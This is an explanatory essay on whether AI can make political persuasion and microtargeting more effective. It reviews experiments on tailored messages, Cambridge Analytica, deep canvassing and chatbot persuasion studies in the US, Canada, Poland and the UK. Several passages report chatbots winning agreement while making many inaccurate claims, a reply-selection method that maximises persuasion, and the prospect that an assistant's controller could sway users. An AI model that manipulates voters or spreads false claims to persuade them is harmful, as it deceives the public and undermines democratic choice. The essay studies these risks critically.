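For the political test, ChatGPT wrote five speeches in favor of climate action, each appealing to a different moral value. Participants divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they found them. People who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the matching speech, but those who cared more about purity or care did not. Even someone who rejected all five speeches had 100 points to divide, so the points show which speeches people preferred but not whether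 any speech changed their views on climate policy.

The strictest of these studies was preregistered (the researchers published their plan before collecting data), and each of its 320 participants read only one climate speech. Participants rated a speech more highly when it matched their politics, but they were not significantly more willing to donate to the politician giving it. In an earlier study, where participants read all five speeches, the difference in willingness to donate was about $2 on a scale that went up to $100.

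Only the last study compared personalized messages with generic ones, and it was about consumer products. A personalized advertisement for a weekend in Rome raised the amount people said they would pay by $117, but one for Nike sneakers made no significant difference. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell in general whether matching messages work better than neutral ones or mismatched messages work worse. A campaign that now sends everyone the same message would gain from personalization only if matching messages work better than neutral ones.

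There is little sign that the messages people rate most highly also change the most minds, so ratings may be of little use in choosing between messages. Across 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings and measured effects, the higher-rated message was more effective in 58 percent of cases, which is not significantly better than chance.

Simchon and colleagues defend their use of ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people find a message and their attitudes or intentions. This correlation describes differences between people, but a campaign has to choose between messages. Suppose environmentalists rate two speeches about a carbon tax highly and then support the tax, while their opponents rate both speeches poorly and oppose it. Ratings and attitudes will be strongly correlated, even if the speech with the lower average rating changed more minds.

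Measuring attitudes directly is better. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) drew on 317 studies and found that when one message had a larger effect than another on attitudes or intentions, it usually had a similarly larger effect on behavior. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured the effect of GPT-4's messages about political issues and found no significant gain from tailoring. They agree in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that this doesn't rule out gains from other methods or better models.

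In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues nevertheless call the persuasive benefits of microtargeting "well-established" and test whether warnings can remove them. The studies of ratings show only that people often prefer messages written in a style that suits them.

The claim about cost has better support. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues compared consumer advertisements tailored to personality by a language model with ones tailored by human experts. The 400 participants preferred the AI's version 51.1 percent of the time, about as often as the experts'. In a second study of 800 people, the advertisements used general techniques, such as citing an authority, and participants preferred the AI's version 59.1 percent of the time. Preferences are a weak guide to persuasion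 here too, but AI can evidently do the copywriter's job at very little cost. Its writing may also improve a generic message at least as much as a tailored one.

### Obama's data team and Cambridge Analytica

Many people believe microtargeting works because of famous campaigns rather than experiments. In one of these, Obama's 2012 campaign, analysts mainly used data to decide whom to contact, rather than what to say to each person. Such campaigns also test their messages. They send several versions of an email to small groups of subscribers, varying the subject line, layout or donation button, and then use the version that raises the most money. They can do this without knowing anything about the recipients' personalities.

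Nickerson's phone experiment for Obama did not test whether messages written for particular kinds of voters worked better than a generic script. It also could not show how many of Obama's votes came from the data operation as a whole, because there was no comparable electorate without such an operation.

The rest of the operation's reputation depends on Obama's victory. Before the 2016 election, journalists wrote that data gave Hillary Clinton a crucial tactical advantage. After she lost, they attributed Trump's victory to his campaign's use of Facebook data. If journalists judge whose data was powerful by who won, a victory cannot also be evidence that data wins elections.

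Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Trump in 2016, made much larger claims. It had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a personality-quiz app that also collected data on quiz-takers' friends. Baldwin-Philippi points out that the firm could assign every American adult a personality category even if the categories were inaccurate and unrelated to people's politics. One influential article supported the firm's claims by reporting that the Trump campaign had tested 175,000 variations of its advertisements. Baldwin-Philippi notes that these tests were ordinary comparisons of one advertisement with another and did not depend on the five personality traits the firm said it could predict.

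The firm also changed its account. In March 2017, its executives conceded to the *New York Times* that it had never used personality profiles in the Trump campaign. It had used them earlier for Ted Cruz, who lost the Republican nomination to Trump.

The UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, investigated the firm for breaches of data protection law and reported her findings to Parliament in October 2020. Her office examined the firm's computers and internal messages and found mostly well-known methods and commonly available technology. The firm claimed in its marketing material to have more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, which Denham thought was probably an exaggeration. Its models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data had been used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anybody else. Some staff also doubted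 the predictions and were uneasy about the gap between the firm's public claims and its work.

Denham did not measure whether the firm's advertisements changed any votes. But inaccurate profiles limit what tailoring can achieve. Suppose a generic message persuades 20 of every 1,000 readers, a message that fits the reader's personality persuades 22, and a message written for the opposite personality persuades 18. A campaign that profiles everyone correctly gains 2 votes per 1,000 readers over the generic message. If it profiles 70 percent of them correctly, the gain falls to 0.8 votes, and if it profiles half correctly, the gain disappears.

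The studies of rated persuasiveness mostly avoided this loss because their participants had filled in personality questionnaires, which very few voters do for a campaign.

### What campaigns know about individual voters

Hersh's *Hacking the Electorate* explains why campaigns' profiles of voters are rough. He compared states that make different facts about voters public. Where the state registers voters by party, campaigns have a good idea of who their supporters are. Where it doesn't, they guess from information such as a person's neighborhood or the primaries they voted in, and they make more mistakes. Several southern states also record race, which lets campaigns there target Black voters much more precisely than elsewhere. Hersh finds that these differences in state law matter a great deal, because campaigns see voters mostly through public records. The differences would hardly matter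 if commercial data gave campaigns a detailed picture of each person.

AI cannot fix inaccurate personal data simply by writing better. In Oxford's example, a public voter file would give the woman's age and, in some states, her party. The campaign would usually have to guess her degree and lack of religion from commercial data or her neighborhood. A language model can write a fluent message based on those guesses, but if they are wrong, the message could be less persuasive than a generic one. AI might improve the guesses, or campaigns might collect better data by getting voters to talk to a chatbot. Either would strengthen the case for tailoring, but the 2012 and 2016 campaigns offer no evidence of how much.

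Campaigns' heavy spending on data is poor evidence that tailoring works, because much of what they buy is useful even if everyone receives the same message. According to Baldwin-Philippi, data has been much more useful for raising money and getting supporters to vote than for changing minds. She also cites research on British campaigns whose targeted advertisements largely repeated the themes of their national ones, so even campaigns that can tailor their messages may do little tailoring.

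Publicity is even weaker evidence. Cambridge Analytica was selling a service, so it had reason to exaggerate, and its critics often accepted its claims because they made the scandal more alarming. The firm's use of Facebook data was a serious invasion of privacy whether or not it won any votes. Baldwin-Philippi warns that regulators who assume data-driven campaigning is highly persuasive may pay too little attention to privacy, discrimination and disclosure.

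## The view that conversation is the real change

People who hold the third view of the threat think a chatbot's ability to converse matters more than personal data, because campaigns could previously hold only as many conversations as their canvassers had time for. A chatbot can ask voters what they think and answer their objections for as long as they are willing to type, without needing any data about them beforehand.

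In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Bailey and Torres (2025) focus on money. Campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 election cycle. Bailey and Torres expect cheap chatbots to give poorer campaigns a kind of personal contact that used to take a large budget and staff. Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary for *Nature*, that conversation could make AI systems much more influential than conventional campaign media.

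### Long conversations on the doorstep

The precedent is deep canvassing, which activists in Los Angeles developed after California voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008. Deep canvassers talk with a voter for ten minutes or more, whereas ordinary canvassers deliver a script and move on. They ask about the voter's experiences, listen without judging and tell a personal story in return.

*Science* retracted the first well-known study of persuasion through conversation in 2015, after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found irregularities in its data. Broockman and Kalla then ran their own experiment, reported in *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016). In South Florida, 56 canvassers talked with 501 voters, either about transgender people or, for comparison, about recycling. The conversations about transgender people reduced prejudice by more than homophobia fell among Americans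 on average between 1998 and 2012, and the effect lasted at least three months.

In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman reported three larger field experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the first, about unauthorized immigrants, voters' attitudes improved for at least four months when canvassers made arguments and also exchanged stories with them, but did not change when canvassers made the same arguments alone. The effects across the three experiments were between 0.04 and 0.08 standard deviations. An effect of 0.08 would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile of opinion.

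Long conversations can have lasting effects on real voters, but the effects were small in the bigger experiments and concerned attitudes toward groups of people, not candidates. Ordinary canvassers talk to two to four people an hour, so 100,000 conversations would take them at least 25,000 hours, and deep canvassing is slower still. A chatbot could hold all 100,000 conversations in one evening, provided that many people were willing to talk to it.

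### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on chatbots, which tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In each conversation, the model had instructions to argue for one of 707 positions on political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. An effect of 9 points means the average final rating was 9 points higher than in a control group, which could happen without many people changing sides.

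Some participants read a 200-word message by the same AI instead of talking to it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversation added 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. This is the most direct evidence for the third view, because the model was the same and only the format changed. But the message alone produced about two-thirds of the chatbot's effect. If these figures held in a campaign, the chatbot would win more support than the text only if people took up the conversation more than about two-thirds as often as they read the message.

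When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

They also tested several ways of making the chatbots more persuasive. The table shows the average gain from each, in points on the same scale.

| Change | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 | 6.9 |
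| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

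The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model like this, and many run on a laptop, so a campaign could build a persuasive chatbot without any AI company's permission.

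Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same later training. Among commercial models, whose makers train them in different and mostly secret ways, size did not predict persuasiveness well. The newer GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, which are both probably much larger. The newer GPT-4o was also considerably more persuasive than the older version, which is thought to be the same size, so the gain seems to have come from changes OpenAI made in later training, whether or not it intended that effect.

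### More facts and more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions for the chatbots. Instructions to provide facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the chatbots were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction.

The success of deep canvassing is not much of a guide to what chatbots can do. Human canvassers did not change minds with arguments alone but succeeded when they exchanged stories, while chatbots did best when they gave many arguments. This may be partly because a chatbot has no experiences of its own to share. The topics also differed, and prejudice against a group may respond to different things than opinions about rail fares or taxes do.

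To see why the factual approach worked, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 when instructed to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight sets to compare, its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. In a broader and more convincing analysis of all the experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the differences in persuasiveness.

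Many of the claims were wrong. The researchers used an AI system with web search to rate 466,769 of them, after checking that its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when it was told to use facts and 78 percent under other instructions. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

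Lisa Argyle, who researches political persuasion, calls such fabrications "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance" in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. However, the errors do not seem to make chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive either, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Cornell University's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

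If Rand is right, a campaign could spread many false claims without intending to. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, roughly 30 percent of them inaccurate.

### Chatbots in three national elections

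Voters' opinions on policy help a candidate only indirectly. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, therefore tested chatbots that argued for actual candidates. About two months before the 2024 American election, they asked 2,306 people to rate their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Each person also named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that had read these answers and argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random.

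News reports most often repeat the finding that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. Waldron describes this as roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. These figures are from Waldron. Science News attributes the larger shift to Harris voters, but Bailey and Torres agree with Waldron.

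That comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage because it uses the group that moved most, while the usual figures for advertisements average over all voters. Also, a shift of 3.9 points could mean that a Trump voter went from 95 to 91 and still voted for Trump. Stated vote choice gives a fairer comparison. The share of people saying they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points among those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. Coppock and colleagues estimated that a presidential advertisement in 2016 moved vote choice by 0.7 points. By this measure, a conversation of about six minutes was two to three times as effective as an advertisement, although Lin and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the conversation and had no control group.

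The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland in 2025. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians, on Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and 2,118 Poles, on Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. In both countries, people assigned to opposite chatbots ended up about 10 points apart on the preference scale, compared with 2.9 points in the United States. These gaps combine the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so a campaign with the only chatbot in the race might gain about half as much. Canadian vote intentions were consistent with this, as support for Carney rose by 5.0 points after a conversation with the pro-Carney chatbot, and support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after one with the pro-Poilievre chatbot when it was free to use facts.

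Facts mattered here too. When the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts, the gap between the two sides fell by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. They also tried withholding participants' answers from the chatbot, but only in Poland, where it made no significant difference.

Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more errors. The others also made errors, such as one pro-Harris chatbot's claim that Harris supported Medicare for All, a plan for universal government health insurance that she had dropped by 2024.

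The evidence that these effects last is weaker than some summaries suggest. Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and 84 percent replied. They estimate that about a third of the original change in candidate preference remained. Vargiu and Nai present this as a response to critics who expect the effect to vanish, and Bailey and Torres call the effects durable.

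The estimate is based on whether the people who moved most during the conversation were still furthest from their starting point a month later. This could be true even if the chatbot had no lasting effect. A single rating on a 100-point scale is a rough measure of what someone thinks, so a second rating taken minutes later would help to predict the third even if nobody had tried to persuade them. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. In that comparison, about 26 percent of the effect on candidate preference remained, but the remaining effect was not statistically significant. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one, but there was no difference in the share choosing Trump. The follow-up was too small to show whether the effect lasted. Hackenburg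 and colleagues' results on policy issues are better evidence that part of it lasts a month.

### Newer models against a campaign advertisement

None of these experiments compared the chatbot with a real advertisement. Kalla's team made that comparison in 2025 with an older version of Claude and found no significant difference. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) repeated it with newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and reached a different conclusion.

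They ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people in total. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video arguing that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, some discussed the question with one of four chatbots, and a control group watched something unrelated. The video raised the share supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points, a clear difference given standard errors of about 1 point. The video did about as well as the human-made one in the 2025 study, so the change seems to come from better chatbots.

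A second comparison, on raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour, failed because a technical fault left the video blank. Chen and colleagues instead used the result for a similar video from their 2025 study. After adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants, they put the video's effect at 5.9 points, against 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots again had the larger effect, but much of the gap comes from the adjustment, since the video's original effect was 9.7 points.

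In November 2025 they tested newer models, and this time the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows the increase in the share of people taking the chatbot's side.

| First experiment, immigration | Points | Second experiment, both issues | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | GPT-5 | 15.6 |
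| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | Grok 4 | 11.8 |

Claude came first and Grok last in both experiments, though Grok narrowly beat GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage in the first. The gap between first and last is fairly secure, but the differences among the models in between are too small to mean much. The second experiment had no advertisement, so only four of the seven models were compared directly with one, and only on immigration. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe frontier models in general as more persuasive than campaign advertisements and as "a potential threat to democratic societies".

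This is a significant change of mind for researchers who had found no advantage a year earlier. But the experiment can't show that conversation was responsible, because nobody read a written message by the same models. The chatbots may have done better partly because their arguments were better or because participants spent longer on them. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote more than 600 words, several times as much as a speaker can say in a short video. A campaign could also show its advertisement more than once in the time a conversation takes.

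Chen and colleagues also gave half the chatbots the instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, telling them to rely on facts and evidence. On average, the instructions made no difference. In the second experiment, the effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 points for Claude and from 10.4 to 13.7 for Grok, but fell from 20.4 to 11.0 for GPT-5. The gains for Claude and Grok are well within the margin of error. The drop for GPT-5 is more believable because GPT-4.1 also became less persuasive in the first experiment, by 4.4 points.

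This casts doubt on the idea that more facts always persuade more people. The instructions made the newer models cite more sources and numbers, but conversations that contained more of them were no more persuasive. The earlier finding may still hold on most subjects, since Hackenburg and colleagues covered hundreds of issues and Chen and colleagues only two. Or it may be out of date, if newer models already offer as much evidence as people can absorb.

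Opinions changed most when the chatbot urged people to act, for example by calling a state representative. This is probably weak evidence that the urging caused the change, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who already seems to agree. Chen and colleagues give a similar warning.

The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025. Companies have released stronger ones since, but a newer model is not necessarily more persuasive. Grok 4 was far more capable than the version of Claude that Kalla's team tested in 2025, but the results for commercial models suggest that persuasiveness depends more on how a company trains its model than on how capable the model is.

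### Paid participants and easy questions

All the participants in these AI experiments had signed up for paid surveys. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, they could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, so people seem to find these conversations interesting once they have started. That doesn't show that they would start one with a campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on their results, and Waldron reports that Rand makes the same point. Vargiu and Nai add that voters outside an experiment hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

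Chen and colleagues suggest that as people come to rely on AI assistants for political information, whoever controls an assistant could influence them without first having to attract their attention. This is a serious possibility, but it is a different threat from microtargeting by campaigns. It would require the cooperation of the company that runs the assistant, or of someone who had tampered with it.

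Participants may also have trusted the chatbots more than they would trust a campaign's chatbot. The researchers report that in the American experiment they told participants that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how people and AI interact, and revealed the AI's instructions only afterwards. A voter who opens a chat window with a candidate's logo has more reason to be suspicious. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the three-country study, states instead that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

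Another weakness is that Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. In their 2025 study, about 5 of the 13 points remained a month later. If the same proportion of the new effects lasted, the chatbots' lead over the advertisement would shrink from 6.8 points to about 2.6. Politeness may also explain some of the immediate change. People who have just spent several minutes hearing one side, and can guess what the researchers are testing, may shift their answer a little without changing their mind. Politeness is a less likely explanation for effects that remain after a month.

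The last objection is that policy opinions move more easily than votes. Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot question on legalizing some psychedelic drugs, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows how far apart people ended up, on a 100-point scale, after talking to chatbots on opposite sides.

| Contest | Gap in points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
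| Polish president, 2025 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Massachusetts ballot question, 2024 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

The Massachusetts figure comes from only 193 people and leaves out those with strong views, which makes it look larger beside the others. Even so, the effects fall in the order that Kalla and Broockman's research on human campaigning would predict. The largest was on the ballot measure, where voters had the least information. Trump and Harris were already very familiar to voters, but Carney and Nawrocki had never held elected office before their campaigns, so many voters may have been hearing the chatbot's information for the first time.

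Chatbots may therefore persuade people better than advertisements do and still face the same resistance. In an American presidential race, even paid participants who gave the chatbot their full attention changed their views only a little.

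## How much tailoring adds to a good generic message

A chatbot can persuade people it knows nothing about in advance, so the case for using personal data depends on how much persuasion the data adds. Tailoring messages to each voter is worthwhile only if it persuades more people than sending everyone the best single message. Comparing tailored messages with no message can't show this, because a generic message also persuades people.

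### When tailoring can pay

Tailoring can beat the best generic message only if different people respond best to different messages. It isn't enough for some people to respond more strongly than others. The table gives the persuasion effects, in points, of a campaign's two messages, A and B, on young and old voters in two hypothetical districts. Each district has equal numbers of young and old voters.

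| | Young, A | Young, B | Old, A | Old, B | Best single message | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First district | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 (A) | 3.0 |
| Second district | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 (A) | 3.5 |

In the first district, young voters respond twice as strongly as old ones, but A works best on both groups, so the campaign should send A to everyone. Knowing each voter's age doesn't help it choose a message, but could still help it choose whom to contact. If it can afford to reach only half the district, it should contact the young half. In the second district, old voters respond better to B, so tailoring adds half a point, a gain of 17 percent.

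The gain from tailoring looks larger when the comparison is with a weaker alternative. In the second district, tailoring is 27 percent better than giving each voter message A or B at random, and 75 percent better than sending each group the message that suits the other. Researchers have used all of these comparisons, which explains much of their disagreement.

### Learning from tests which advertisement suits whom

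*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) compared tailoring with the best single message, using video advertisements about universal basic income and a bill to reform American immigration law. MIT News describes the method in its report, *Study*.

In the first phase, more than 23,000 survey participants either watched one of many advertisements or read only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a statistical model that predicted, from a person's traits, which advertisement would move that person most. In the second phase, they recruited over 5,000 new participants. Some saw the advertisement that had done best overall in the first phase, some saw one chosen at random, and some saw the one the model picked for them. Using new participants mattered because a model can look better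 than it is when researchers test it on the same people they used to train it.

Choosing an advertisement for each person was about 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the single best one. If the best advertisement raised support for a policy by 3 points, tailored advertisements would raise it by about 5. This is the strongest evidence that tailoring can add a lot to a good generic message.

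The gain appeared mainly on one of the two issues, however. It was also smaller in a second experiment, where the model chose which policy to raise with each person instead of finding the best argument for a fixed policy. The first experiment is closer to a ballot measure campaign, which has one policy to promote, and the second is closer to a candidate's campaign, which can talk about taxes to one voter and schools to another.

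The researchers also varied how many traits the model used to match each person with an advertisement, from one to four. The traits included party, ideology, age and moral values. Matching on one trait worked as well as matching on several. One likely reason is that the traits overlap, so a person's party predicts much of their ideology and some of their values. Another is that finer matching requires more data. If 1,000 people test each advertisement, splitting them into two parties leaves about 500 in each group, but splitting them by four yes-or-no traits makes 16 groups of about 60, too few to show which advertisement works best in each. A good model can use data from one group to improve its estimates for others, but estimating how traits combine still requires many more people.

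These results suggest that a campaign can tailor its messages without the thousands of facts about each voter that Cambridge Analytica advertised. Knowing a voter's party may be enough, and in many states that is in the public voter file. The campaign would still need a varied set of advertisements and a large test. At the $2.50 per respondent that Hewitt and colleagues assume, testing on 23,000 people would cost about $58,000. A Senate campaign could easily afford that, but most local campaigns could not.

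### Messages that AI writes from personal data

A language model can use a description of a person to write a message for them, without anyone first testing which messages work on similar people. Hackenburg and Margetts tested this approach with GPT-4 in July 2023, on 8,587 Americans recruited online.

Participants first reported ten of their traits, including age, occupation, religion and party. Hackenburg and Margetts chose these traits partly because campaigns can find them in voter databases. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four issues while the participant waited. For most participants, it received between one and nine of their traits. GPT-4 was told to use these to choose its arguments and tone, but not to mention them. Other participants read a generic message, written without any personal data, or one tailored to traits they did not have. A control group read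 nothing. The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion, in points.

| Issue | Generic | Tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages did worse than the generic ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. They did significantly worse on China and NATO. The published P value of 0.226 implies an interval of about −3.6 to 0.9 points for the average effect of tailoring. The experiment is therefore consistent with a gain of up to about 14 percent over the generic message, but not with one of 70 percent.

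If the experiment had compared the tailored messages only with wrongly tailored ones, tailoring would have looked much more useful. The tailored messages were about 55 percent more effective on average, although this difference was not significant either. On NATO they were almost six times as effective, and that difference was significant. GPT-4 could evidently write messages that suited some people better than others, but its generic messages did even better.

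Giving GPT-4 more traits did not clearly help. Each additional trait was associated with 0.13 more points of persuasion, which is not significantly different from zero, and no single trait was more useful than the others. People over 45 did respond significantly better to tailored messages than younger people, but Hackenburg and Margetts tested six traits for such differences, so one positive result could easily be due to chance.

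They suggest several explanations. The best arguments may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may have been inaccurate about what people in each group believed, or it may have produced stereotyped appeals that ignored differences within a group. Participants who read tailored messages were 3 percentage points more likely to guess that an AI had written them, which fits the last explanation but doesn't prove it.

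The biggest difference from Tappin and colleagues' experiment is how messages were matched to people. Tappin and colleagues' model was fitted to thousands of responses, while GPT-4 had no such data. Political professionals are poor at predicting which message will persuade the public, so it would be surprising if a language model from 2023 could reliably predict which would persuade a 50-year-old Catholic electrician.

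Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two more experiments with GPT-4, one about immigration and the other about teachers' political views in the classroom, on about 3,700 Americans in total. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion with a generic message, a message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs, or a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly. A fourth group had a "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions to help people find their own reasons for changing their minds.

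The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation all had similar effects, and the interview often did worst. The researchers had expected the interview to have the largest effect and the generic message the smallest. Most of the effects on opinion were between 2.5 and 4 points. Participants also became more willing to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 argued for, and tailoring made no clear difference to this either.

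Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could have detected a difference between treatments of about 1.5 points or more. They describe this as sensitive, and it is enough to detect the differences that theories of persuasion usually predict. But when a generic message has an effect of about 3 points, a 1.5-point difference is a 50 percent gain. These experiments are therefore good evidence against a gain as large as the one Tappin and colleagues found, but they could easily have missed a 20 percent gain.

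The same problem affects Argyle and colleagues' finding on conversation. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' later experiments, conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a written message. On a 3-point effect, that would add 1.5 points, which is right at the limit of what Argyle and colleagues could detect. Their conversations were also short, a few minutes at most.

Argyle and colleagues also compared what GPT-4 wrote for each group. The tailored messages differed from the generic ones in presentation, but one-sentence summaries of their main arguments overlapped heavily. They saw this overlap as a strength because it meant they were testing customization rather than the quality of the arguments. It may also help explain why tailoring added so little. If GPT-4 makes much the same case to everyone and changes only the wording, there is little to gain from matching messages to people.

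### Personal data in a conversation

The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments were large enough to detect small effects. They tried three ways of giving a chatbot personal information. In the simplest, they put the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it into the chatbot's instructions. In the second, they trained the model on past conversations together with the participants' opinions, explanations and nine other facts, such as age and party. In the third, a separate model used all this information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

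Using personal information produced a real but very small average gain of 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the three methods added more than a point in any experiment. The chatbots moved opinion by about 8.5 points without personal information, so adding it made them roughly 5 percent more persuasive.

A campaign working from a voter file might achieve even less, because the participants had told the researchers in their own words what they thought about the issue and why.

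The 5 percent measures only the gain from giving the chatbot personal data before the conversation starts. Without that data, the chatbot can still tailor its replies to what the person writes, which may be why the data adds so little. This could also explain why withholding participants' earlier answers made no significant difference in Lin and colleagues' experiment in Poland.

### Studies that found larger gains

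Most of the studies that appear to show much larger benefits from tailoring did not compare it with the best generic message. In an experiment during the 2020 presidential election, Jacobs-Harukawa showed people one of five advertisements attacking Joe Biden and trained a model to predict which would work best on each viewer. Among people who supported neither party and had not yet voted, using the model to choose the advertisement raised the share who opposed Biden by 8.7 points and lowered the share intending to vote for him by 7.1 points.

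The comparison group saw a randomly chosen advertisement, so part of the gain could have come from avoiding the weakest advertisements. The campaign could also have done that by showing everyone the best one. The 7.1-point gain also comes from one subgroup and is about ten times the effect that Coppock and colleagues estimated for a presidential advertisement compared with no political advertisement. An effect that large would need a larger replication before a campaign could rely on it.

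Salvi and colleagues had people debate online with either GPT-4 or another person. In some debates, the opponent received details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with these details had roughly 80 percent higher odds of moving toward their opponent's position than people who debated a human who lacked them. This figure combines the effects of using personal data and of replacing a human debater with GPT-4. Even without the details, GPT-4 did somewhat better than the human debaters, though the difference was not statistically significant. The gain from personal data alone must therefore have been smaller than 80 percent.

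*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) did include generic messages, and it measured behavior instead of opinions, though it studied charity rather than politics. Participants read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, then decided how to divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, and others were tailored to one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religion. Each participant saw posts tailored to their own group and posts tailored to a very different one.

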